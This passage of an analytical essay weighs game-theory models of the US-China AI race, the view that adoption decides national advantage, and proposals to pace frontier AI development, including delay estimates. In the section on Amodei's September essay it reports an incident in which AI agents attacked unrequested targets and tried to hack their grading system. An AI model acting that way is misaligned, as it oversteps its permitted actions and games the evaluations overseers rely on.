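The table in their paper has the 2 and the 0 in the opposite order. If the row player's payoff came first, as is usual, a country that held back alone would get 2 and the one that raced would get 0. Restraint would then be better whatever the rival did, and nobody would need a treaty. But in the game described in the text, a country should race if its rival does, which fits the table only if the column player's payoff comes first.

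Let p be the chance that China holds back. If America holds back too, it gets 10 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 10p. If America races, it gets 2 with probability p and 1 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 1 + p. Holding back is better when 10p is more than 1 + p, which is when p is above 1/9. With these payoffs, America should hold back even if it thinks there is only a 12% chance that China will.

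That threshold is very low because of the payoffs in the table. In the earlier example, America needed to be more than 90% sure that China wouldn't build. Both examples describe trust dilemmas, but the table makes mutual restraint far better than racing alone (10 against 2) and being left behind only slightly worse than mutual racing (0 against 1). Someone who thinks a Chinese superintelligence would end American independence would rate being left behind as much worse than mutual racing. If its payoff were −50 instead of 0, America would need to be about 86% sure of Chinese restraint. Katzke and Futerman are right that verification doesn't have to be perfect, but their numbers don't show that poor verification would be enough.

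The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a model that can produce either game. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. One of them is certain to develop AGI. The first to do so gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability x, which is less than 50%. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

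Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The expected gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B), and the loss is c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, it is a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. Once its rival has accelerated, a country loses c whatever it does, so it always does better to accelerate too.

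For example, suppose first place is worth 100, second place is worth 20, and a country that doesn't accelerate has a 20% chance of beating one that does. If both countries take the baseline pace, each has an even chance of winning and can expect 60. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, which adds 0.3 × 80, or 24. If acceleration also causes each country a loss of 10, the one that accelerates alone can expect 74, which is still better than 60. If the loss is 40, it can expect only 44 and would do better at the baseline pace, even though the prize is the same.

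The model also has a simple rule for trust. When c is larger than the gain, a country should hold back if the chance that its rival will hold back exceeds the gain divided by c. Katzke and Futerman's payoffs happen to fit this model exactly, and so do the ones that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum used to illustrate the racing view:

| Payoffs | Gain from racing alone, before costs | Shared cost | Game | Confidence needed in the rival's restraint |
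|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing view, as illustrated by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 2 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma | No amount is enough |
| Example with a cost of 10 | 24 | 10 | Prisoner's dilemma | No amount is enough |
| Example with a cost of 40 | 24 | 40 | Trust dilemma | 60% |
| Katzke and Futerman | 1 | 9 | Trust dilemma | 11% |

A prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma only if the payoff for racing alone falls below the payoff for mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revisions to the racers' payoff table show that making mutual racing worse isn't enough. They first cut the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of the dangers, which leaves a prisoner's dilemma. Then they cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the winner would get a decisive advantage. This only ties it with mutual restraint, and a country still never does worse by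 racing. They get a trust dilemma when they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, on the grounds that cooperation and deterrence would reduce the risks. Their conclusion therefore depends on how much good cooperation would do, as well as on how bad a race would be.

People who disagree about the game mostly disagree about how much better it is to come first than second, how much a country improves its chances by rushing, and how much danger the rush creates. Abraham and colleagues treat the danger as independent of the prize, and list this among the model's limitations. Katzke and Futerman argue that the two rise together, because a system strong enough to defeat a superpower would also be terrible to lose control of. If the expected harm from rushing is always at least half the gap between first and second place, the game is a trust dilemma however large the prize becomes, because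 0.5 − x is always less than half. This seems like the best way to put their case, though nobody has shown that the expected harm is that large.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, calculates how likely losing control has to be for the race to become a trust dilemma. The chance has to exceed 10% if losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, and 50% if the two are equally large. In this model, the badness of losing to the rival doesn't affect these thresholds, because under mutual restraint nobody builds anything and so nobody loses. It does affect how sure each side needs to be that the other will hold back.

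In the RAND model, by contrast, restraint only means building more slowly. One country still gets AGI first, so both still fear losing even when both are careful. The model's result about how fast to build therefore doesn't establish that two countries could agree not to build at all.

Abraham and colleagues extend their model to repeated rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and countries earn something from their progress in the meantime. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, restraint can last if a careful country earns more in the meantime than one that accelerates alone. In the example with a cost of 10, accelerating alone brings a net gain of 14. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each round, a careful country has to earn an extra 0.74 per round to remove the temptation to accelerate. At 50%, it has to earn an extra 14. Restraint gets harder as AGI gets closer, and it is not obvious that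 a careful country earns more even now, since faster progress brings in customers.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Repeated play, new "wonder weapons" and the option of a pre-emptive strike make this competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds shared existential risks, such as misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems.

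A Lowy Institute commentary describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe but fear the other side's success more. It presents this as a reason deterrence fails. But the same behaviour occurs in a trust dilemma when neither side trusts the other enough. Mutual racing is stable in both games, so we couldn't tell which one two countries were in just by seeing them race. In a trust dilemma, though, good enough evidence of the other side's restraint would persuade each country to stop.

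### Governments, firms and leaders

All of these payoffs are assumptions, and nobody has measured c. The models help identify what someone must believe to favour a race, but they can't show that the belief is wrong.

They also usually give both countries the same beliefs. Suppose Washington thinks the shared cost is 40 and Beijing thinks it is 10. Beijing then accelerates whatever Washington does. If Washington knows this, it does better to accelerate too, and gets 20 instead of −4. A race can therefore start because just one government thinks control is easy. Katzke and Futerman suggest that states that saw each other as rational would have little need for strong verification, but this works only if each also knows that the other is worried about the dangers. For the same reason, restraint that depends on American officials assuming the worst about China, as Kuiken recommends, is unlikely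 to last. In either game, a country that is sure its rival is racing will race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case, but reply that nobody is certain to race and that America makes China more likely to race by starting a race itself.

Private companies do most of the building, and their incentives differ from a country's. A company's owners collect much of the reward for coming first but bear only a small share of the harm from a global disaster, so a race that is a trust dilemma for governments may still be a prisoner's dilemma for companies. There are also more companies than countries in the race. If five companies each have an independent 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is 59%. Abraham and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that countries guide their companies' choices. A government could make that assumption true by passing a law,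 and would have to do so before it could credibly promise restraint to anyone else.

Companies also influence what governments believe. Rendall and colleagues note that the technology industry does much of the lobbying that relies on the story of a race with China. They compare this to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats. They concede that some of these people probably believe what they say.

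*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, and takes this as a sign that cooperation should be possible given their own estimates. But their companies are still building advanced AI. The two men may not trust their competitors to stop, or they may value winning more than the model assumes. One commenter on the post suggests a personal reason, which is that superintelligence could let people live more or less indefinitely instead of dying of old age. A leader who thinks this way might accept a risk that would be foolish for the country to take.

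Rendall and colleagues doubt that limits on AI development would last forever, because better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They put more hope in countries sharing what they learn about keeping such systems under control, which requires much less trust. Each country has a reason to share this knowledge because none gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. The United States set a precedent during the Cold War when it shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

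## The case that adoption decides the lead

In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries rose during earlier technological revolutions by spreading new technologies widely through their economies, and that it mattered much less who invented them. If AI follows the same pattern, a country could have the best models in the world and still fall behind. By contrast, people who argue over whether to race mostly agree that the country with the most powerful AI will gain the most from it.

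Ding's theory is about general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. These keep improving for decades, have uses in most industries, and pay off fully only after other technologies and ways of working have changed to fit them, which happens slowly. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Allan Dafoe, 2021), a paper on technology and military strength, explains that a factory owner who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved very little energy. The large gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor, which meant rearranging the building and the work. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the horsepower in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55% by 1919. The full effect on productivity came only in the 1920s, about four decades after the main inventions.

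The older view is that a country rises by dominating innovation in a few fast-growing industries, or "leading sectors". Ding tests the two theories against three industrial revolutions. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) go over his cases in *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a roundtable of reviews with a reply from Ding:

- Britain led the first because mechanisation spread across many industries. Its trade associations supported a large class of engineers and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs.
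- The United States overtook Britain in the second. Germany had the star chemists, but American firms spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through manufacturing and used basic chemical processes in many industries.
- Japan dominated much of consumer electronics in the 1980s, so the older theory would have had it overtake the United States. But computers spread faster and further through the American economy, which then had a productivity boom in the 1990s.

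In Ding's account, the winners all had a way of training large numbers of ordinary engineers. Britain had mechanics' institutes with night lectures, and late twentieth-century America had computer science degrees. Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China to train AI engineers on that scale. He complains that American policymakers are fixated on stopping inventions from leaking to China, and he warns them against turning away Chinese students, who add to America's supply of AI engineers.

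### Was Japan just too small?

David Kang, one of the reviewers, raises the most serious historical objection. He argues that Japan was never likely to catch up because it had far fewer people. If he is right, slow computerisation isn't needed to explain why Japan didn't catch up.

Ding replies that Japan's challenge was real. He says that in the early 1990s its income per head peaked at around 85% of America's and its total GDP reached 71%. But these figures can't be in the same prices. Ding estimates that Japan had about half of America's population, so 85% of America's income per head would give it only about 43% of America's GDP. The 71% probably reflects market exchange rates at a time when the yen was very strong. On the lower figure, Japan would have needed about twice America's income per head to match its GDP, which nobody expected.

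Population size also helps explain why America overtook Britain, since America had nearly twice as many people by 1900. It doesn't explain Britain's rise, because France had a much larger population. So Ding's history supports a more modest claim than the one he makes, which is that adoption affects how much each worker produces, but a country's total strength also depends on how many workers it has. Size favors China, which has about four times as many people as the United States. Kang points out that China could match the American economy with a quarter of America's income per head. Ding answers that power depends on efficiency as well as size, because a large population is expensive to look after and police.

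Daniel Drezner, another reviewer, objects that we can identify general-purpose technologies only in hindsight, which makes the theory a poor guide to policy. Ding says that researchers can partly get around this by counting how many different kinds of patent mention a technology. The objection is also weaker for AI, which already has uses in most industries. Drezner also worries that if the effects take decades to appear, few politicians will have much reason to work for them, and this is harder to answer.

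### Electricity and armies

Ding and Dafoe extend the theory to war. They argue that electricity changed armed forces through many separate improvements, including searchlights, field telephones, radio and electrically fired ships' guns. It also let factories mass-produce weapons. Britain had 154 aeroplanes when the First World War began and was building 30,000 a year by the end.

The real military applications of electricity were less dramatic and slower to arrive than the single war-winning weapon many people at the time had expected. The inventor of the Gatling gun, for example, imagined an electrical machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to adopt it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board.

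Some scholars, including Drezner, have argued that general-purpose technologies narrow the gap between strong and weak powers, because private firms develop them and anyone can buy them. Ding and Dafoe think these technologies are more likely to widen it. An army needs engineers, suppliers and repair shops to use such a technology well, and it gets most of these from the civilian economy.

Their main evidence is a comparison of Britain and Russia. The Russian military paid for electrical research, trained scientists and bought more electricity than anyone else in the country, and its electric mines were good enough that Japan sent a delegation to study them. But Russia had no leading electrical company of its own and relied on imported parts, which stopped arriving when war broke out. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only twenty-five telephones.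 The Germans could follow Russian communications and marching orders, and they captured 100,000 men.

Russia's particular weakness seems to have been in technologies that need a broad industrial base. To check whether Russia was simply poor and badly run, Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, a narrow technology from the same period. Russia came much closer to Britain in submarines. It had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and the best of them were as good as any foreign model.

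The check is clever but doesn't settle much. Russia's submarines depended on German engines, so they weren't independent of its electrical weakness, and historians also blame Tannenberg on Russian generals and supply problems. Ding and Dafoe themselves warn against generalising from one case. They still estimate that if AI's military effects take as long as electricity's did, counting from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, the largest will arrive around the 2050s.

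### A competition without a finish line

Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official now at Stanford, applies similar reasoning to current policy. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), he argues that America and China are competing in several areas at once, including the best models, computing infrastructure, the standards other countries adopt, and AI in robots, factories and weapons, and that a lead in one doesn't automatically carry over to the others. American firms control roughly 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms around 10%, but Kahl thought the two countries' best models were already almost equally useful for drafting text or writing routine code. He expects an "asymmetric" world in which America leads in advanced AI services, while China leads in cheap models for other countries and in AI for physical industry. In an earlier piece, *Winning the AI Race is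 More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre counted at least five races, including adoption by the economy and adoption by national security organisations.

*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare, puts more weight on how quickly knowledge leaks. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI disclosed little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Companies can also train a model on a rival's answers. Anthropic reported that three Chinese labs had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Arbel and Tokson conclude that an American lead is worth having but is much like a lead in any other competitive industry,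 so it doesn't justify dropping ordinary safety regulation.

They acknowledge that some leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-printing machines. These depend on factories, capital and practical know-how that outsiders can't easily copy. This suggests how their argument, which stresses that technology spreads quickly, fits with Ding's, which stresses that it spreads slowly. A design can reach a rival country in months, but the engineers and reorganised firms that make good use of it take many years to build up. If both are right, a country will hold only a short lead from inventing AI but could hold a long one from using it.

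A Lowy Institute commentary quotes the writer Dan Wang, who wants America to build more power, revive manufacturing and work out how to get companies and workers to use AI. Otherwise, he argues, China might do better once compute stops being the main constraint. The commentary raises nuclear weapons as a counterexample to the idea that adoption decides the lead. Ding and Dafoe would reply that the bomb had few uses and so was never a general-purpose technology. That is fair, but the history of electricity can't rule out that superintelligence would be more like the bomb.

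Richard Gray and Michael Gary reply differently in CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*. They accept that China puts more emphasis on everyday uses, notably through its "AI+" plan, but think the contrast hides weaknesses in both countries. Chinese subsidies build factories but encourage so much competition that profits suffer; in electric vehicles, total profits fell by 33% between 2017 and 2024. Chinese firms have also been slow to move to cloud computing, which makes AI systems harder to roll out and upgrade. America depends on investors staying confident. Excluding data centres and related equipment, its economy grew by only 0.1% in the first half of 2025. Each country also relies on the other. Airbnb uses a Chinese model for customer service, and 286 Chinese companies are listed on American stock exchanges.

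### Two invented countries

A simple calculation shows how a country with weaker models could gain more from AI:

gain in output = improvement per task × share of tasks affected × share of firms using AI

All the numbers below are invented.

| | Improvement per task | Tasks affected | Firms using AI | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, with stronger models | 30% | 40% | 20% | 2.4% |
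| Country B, with wider use | 20% | 40% | 50% | 4.0% |

A could catch up through better models alone by raising its improvement per task from 30% to 50%, or it could keep its current models and increase the share of its firms using them from a fifth to a third.

The example favours adoption partly because it holds the other terms fixed. Better models usually help with more tasks, as well as improving each task more. If A's next generation of models improved each task by 40% and affected 60% of tasks, A would gain 4.8% and overtake B even if no more firms adopted AI. The formula also treats all firms as the same size. If the 20% of firms using AI in country A produced half of its output, A's gain in the original example would be 6%.

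It also assumes that improvements on separate tasks simply add up. In many jobs they don't, because one step has to wait for another.

### Writing code and shipping it

Software is a good place to look for this problem because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when AI tools were less common.

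The researchers estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. Developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code, made 180% more commits (saved bundles of changes) and worked on 50% more projects. But they put out only 30% more releases (finished versions for people to use). New apps became more common in several of the four marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four.

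Demirer and colleagues think people are the bottleneck, because somebody still has to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate how easily AI output can stand in for this human effort, using a measure called the elasticity of substitution. A value of zero would mean that the two are needed in fixed proportions, and their estimate is 0.25, which is low. To see what this implies, suppose that code (C) and human effort (H) both start at 1 and count equally. The standard formula for output at that elasticity is

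output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code raises output by 21%, but an unlimited amount raises it by only 26% because the human effort hasn't changed. The equal weights are only for illustration, but any weights would put a ceiling on output.

The same study gives some support to the case for building stronger models. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, while all three generations of tools together raised them by 30%, so better tools led to more finished software. The researchers also had no data on software that companies build for their own use, and they caution that their numbers may not carry over to other kinds of work. Hospitals and shipyards, for example, may be limited by something other than a shortage of reviewers.

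### How many firms use AI

The best American figures come from a Census Bureau survey that asks businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025. The bureau then widened its question from AI used to produce goods or services to AI used in any business function. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied, reports that the share on the wider question rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey that ended on 4 October 2026. Use is higher among large firms, and *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) calculates a recent average of 40.7% for those with at least 250 employees. Because these firms' share of output is much larger than their share of all firms, the overall figure understates how much of the American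 economy AI has reached.

Firms can also adopt AI without gaining much from it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, far above the Census figure, probably because the two surveys reach different firms and ask different questions. Yet nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. Executives expected, on average, a 1.4% rise in productivity over the next three. Those who used AI themselves may not have used it heavily, since average use was only an hour and a half a week.

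There seems to be no 2026 survey that puts the same question to American and Chinese firms. CSIS compares three earlier ones, by the software company SAS with Coleman Parkes, by the consultancy McKinsey and by Microsoft:

| Survey | What it measured | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 65% | 83% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Organisations using AI, in North America and Greater China | 57% | 56% |
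| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 26.3% | 15.4% |

China is ahead in the first survey, level in the second and behind in the third. The SAS survey also found American organisations slightly ahead in fully implementing AI. Microsoft's figures are the newest, but they cover people rather than firms. China's rate is lower, but it still comes to about 150 million users, against 58 million Americans, because China's population is larger. This evidence does not show which country is A and which is B.

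### If AI removes the bottlenecks

The main objection to the adoption argument is that AI might drive its own spread. In the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, the reviewers Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI is a special case in this way because it replaces workers. Electricity couldn't redesign a factory or train an electrician, but AI might do the equivalent. If AI could do research and run companies, a country could run more copies of its best system instead of spending decades training engineers. The 26% ceiling in the software example would also disappear, because it applies only while human effort stays fixed. The country with the strongest AI would then tend to lead in adoption too, especially if its AI were also building its own successors.

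The objection seems strong against Ding and Dafoe's timetable. They wrote in 2021 that adoption might be speeding up, and the share of American businesses using AI has since grown quickly. If AI could soon do most of the reorganising itself, it would be surprising if its largest effects didn't come until the 2050s.

It is weaker against the claim that adoption will still take time. Arbel and Tokson expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to limit even AI that improves itself. America has most of the compute, but China had more than five times as many factory robots in 2024 (about 2.03 million compared with 394,000) and generated more than twice as much electricity in 2023, according to CSIS.

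Institutions would also slow adoption. The naval officers who resisted radio understood that they would lose authority, so better engineers wouldn't have changed their minds. A company that refuses to let AI make decisions may lose its customers to one that allows it. An army or a ministry has no such competitor in peacetime, and it took a world war, acts of Congress and presidential orders to make the US Navy fully adopt radio.

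These delays protect the runner-up if they last longer than the leader's head start. Suppose American AI could run a whole company a year before Chinese AI could, but the factories to use it took five years to build. China would have a similar system four years before the American factories opened, and it would have more robots to put that system to work. If AI and robots cut construction to six months, America could have the factories running before China had the system. Cyberattacks need no new factories, so slow construction would protect China's economic position better than its military one.

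## Proposals to stay ahead while holding back from superintelligence

People who reject an all-out race still need a policy on superintelligence, because American companies are getting closer to it. Amodei wants the companies to slow down together and use part of their lead over China to work on safety. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, would rather start with a deal between the two countries. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang would have each country threaten to sabotage the other's bid for superintelligence while competing normally in everything else. None of them wants America to fall behind China, but they disagree about how much a lead can improve safety.

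### Pacing the frontier

In late July 2026, the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* was signed by more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The tools were meant to make a slowdown possible, but the letter did not ask for an immediate one.

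In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for an actual slowdown, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. Second, in the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

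He thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are much more informative, and he believes that "even an extra year or two" of alignment work before they reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

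By pacing, he means that companies keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and that outsiders confirm they have done so. He proposes three steps:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier company gives an outside team roughly the access of an employee, so that the team can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not anyone else did.
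2. Coordination among democracies. Companies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says that some of this is legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

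Amodei combines this with an effort to hold China back. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chip-making equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on China's remote use of data centres abroad. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he thinks democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down more, he expects China to pull ahead and become able to dominate them militarily.

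At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a law:

- Companies assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside bodies they license, test frontier models.
- Every frontier company accepts embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding.
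- The law paces the frontier itself. Amodei favours blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

The most novel of these proposals is Amodei's speed limit on using AI to improve AI. After finishing a much stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait. The company could continue its research with older models in the meantime. Amodei prefers a waiting period to a ban because a ban would forbid a lot of harmless work, such as using models to write data-filtering code, which AI companies have done for years.

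Amodei still rejects a general pause. In the November essay he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are large, and he thinks companies can build it safely. He has since allowed one exception, a verifiable global freeze that includes China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026). But *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he doubts such an agreement could last and prefers measures such as national regulation, chip controls and limits on copying models.

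### Six weeks that delay AI by three days

Anthropic has begun to follow some of these principles voluntarily. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic will also try a 14-day version of the waiting period.

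The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says this is probably a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can continue their other research during the delay and use any better methods they find when the training run starts.

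The waiting period does more. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran it through the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, and Lifland gives the project's own estimates:

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
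| 14-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

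The estimates for the waiting periods assume that companies comply throughout the period of rapid progress. Lifland generously assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. The two sets of estimates come from the same model, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. But Gould and Bostock's explanation for the small effect is easy to believe. They say researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly worse than the new one.

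Amodei and his critics are partly measuring different things. A six-week delay could lose Anthropic customers even if it hardly changes when anyone builds a dangerous system. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post says Anthropic is making other sacrifices too, including moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

### How much time a lead can buy

Suppose America has an eight-month lead, meaning that China needs eight months at its normal speed to reach America's current level. If America slows to half speed, it makes half a month's progress each month while China makes a full month's. China gains half a month every month and draws level after 16 months. In general:

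months until China draws level = lead ÷ (China's speed − America's speed)

If China also slows to three quarters of its former speed, it closes the gap by only a quarter of a month each month, and the lead lasts 32 months.

America makes eight months' progress during the 16 months, so it reaches any given level only eight months later, at most, than it would have at full speed. Stopping completely for eight months would have caused the same delay. The last column of the table below shows how much American AI has been delayed by the time the lead runs out.

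| America's speed | China's speed | Lead runs out after | American delay by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Full | 16 months | 8 months |
| Stopped | Full | 8 months | 8 months |
| Half | Three quarters | 32 months | 16 months |
| Three quarters | Three quarters | Never | No limit |

If China keeps going at full speed, the United States can delay only for as long as its lead, and the delay uses that lead up. Amodei wants an extra year or two but says that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On his own figures, using the whole lead would give him one year at best. The rest has to come from slowing China, which is why export controls matter so much to his plan. Anthropic similarly credits American export controls with helping to preserve the democracies' large lead in compute.

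China might also slow down without new controls, because some of its progress comes from following America. Lifland and colleagues argue that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have worse algorithms to steal and weaker models to distil (to imitate by training on their answers).

To see how much this could matter, suppose that half of China's progress is its own and half depends on following America. When America slows to half speed, the second half of China's progress slows too. China's speed becomes ½ + (½ × ½), or three quarters, so the lead lasts 32 months even without tighter export controls. If *a* is the share of its progress that China would make on its own, the result is simple:

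longest delay America can afford = lead ÷ *a*

With an eight-month lead, America could pause for eight months before China caught up if China's progress were fully independent, 16 months if half of it were, and 32 months if only a quarter were. China's dependence also makes racing less useful. If half of China's progress came from following America and America doubled its speed, China would speed up by half, and America would pull ahead only half as fast as it would from an independent rival.

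All of these values of *a* are invented, and the true value might change as soon as America slowed down. Chinese researchers might do more original work if they had less to copy. But a follower that has nearly caught up also has little left to copy, so the last few months of the gap could be the hardest to close.

The eight-month figure also covers only the best models. Slowing their development would not help America catch up in areas where it is already behind, such as factory robots.

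### Too much or too little

*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argues that there are two ways to win in AI, and that Amodei's plan threatens both. One is to reach superintelligence first, and the other is to make the open-weight model that the rest of the world builds on. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model. Leavy thinks China already leads in these models, and reports that people downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months. Amodei wants inspections, tests before release and an owner who can withdraw a dangerous model, but nobody can withdraw a model that millions of people have downloaded. President Trump was harsher and called the slowdown push a conspiracy that benefits China, according to *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026).

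The objection about open models has some force, particularly for anyone who thinks adoption determines which country leads. But Congress could limit the rules to frontier models, leaving American companies free to release open models a generation behind those.

The objection about superintelligence depends on how much the plan would slow America down. On Lifland's estimates, a 60- to 90-day wait would delay America by about five months at most, which is less than the lead Amodei describes. If half of China's progress came from following America, a five-month delay would shorten the lead by only two and a half months. That loss matters, but it would put China ahead only if America's lead were already very small.

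Lighter safety rules would reduce America's lead even less. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that disclosure and testing requirements would add 1% to 2% to the cost of training. If America could train a model ten times as large as China's best before the rules, it could train one about 9.8 times as large afterwards. The essay also cites a projection that selling China advanced chips could cut America's compute advantage from between tenfold and thirtyfold to about twofold. It seems odd to worry about the safety rules and not the chip sales. But the essay's estimate covers rules that leave the speed of development almost unchanged, so it doesn't apply to a slowdown of a year or more.

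People who worry about superintelligence complain that the plan does too little. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's current proposals wouldn't gain the year or two he wants. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and encouraging others to race. Amodei concedes that staying in front speeds up the whole field, but argues that a leading company can also pull its competitors towards better safety practices. For example, he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies soon take an interest in the practice.

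This second complaint seems stronger than the first, at least for the measures Anthropic has adopted so far. A three-day delay can't lose a lead of several months, but it can't do much for safety either. Amodei can reply that these are first steps and that his proposed agency could lengthen the wait. A longer wait would do more for safety but also use up more of the lead, so he would then need a better answer to Leavy.

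Lifland and colleagues offer four stronger tools, any of which the government could use at home:

- A temporary pause on improving frontier models. Companies could be required to spend all of their compute on running existing models for customers.
- Minimum shares of compute for safer uses, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results the company publishes. That would leave 5% for everything else, including making models stronger.
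- A rule that only older models can help with AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
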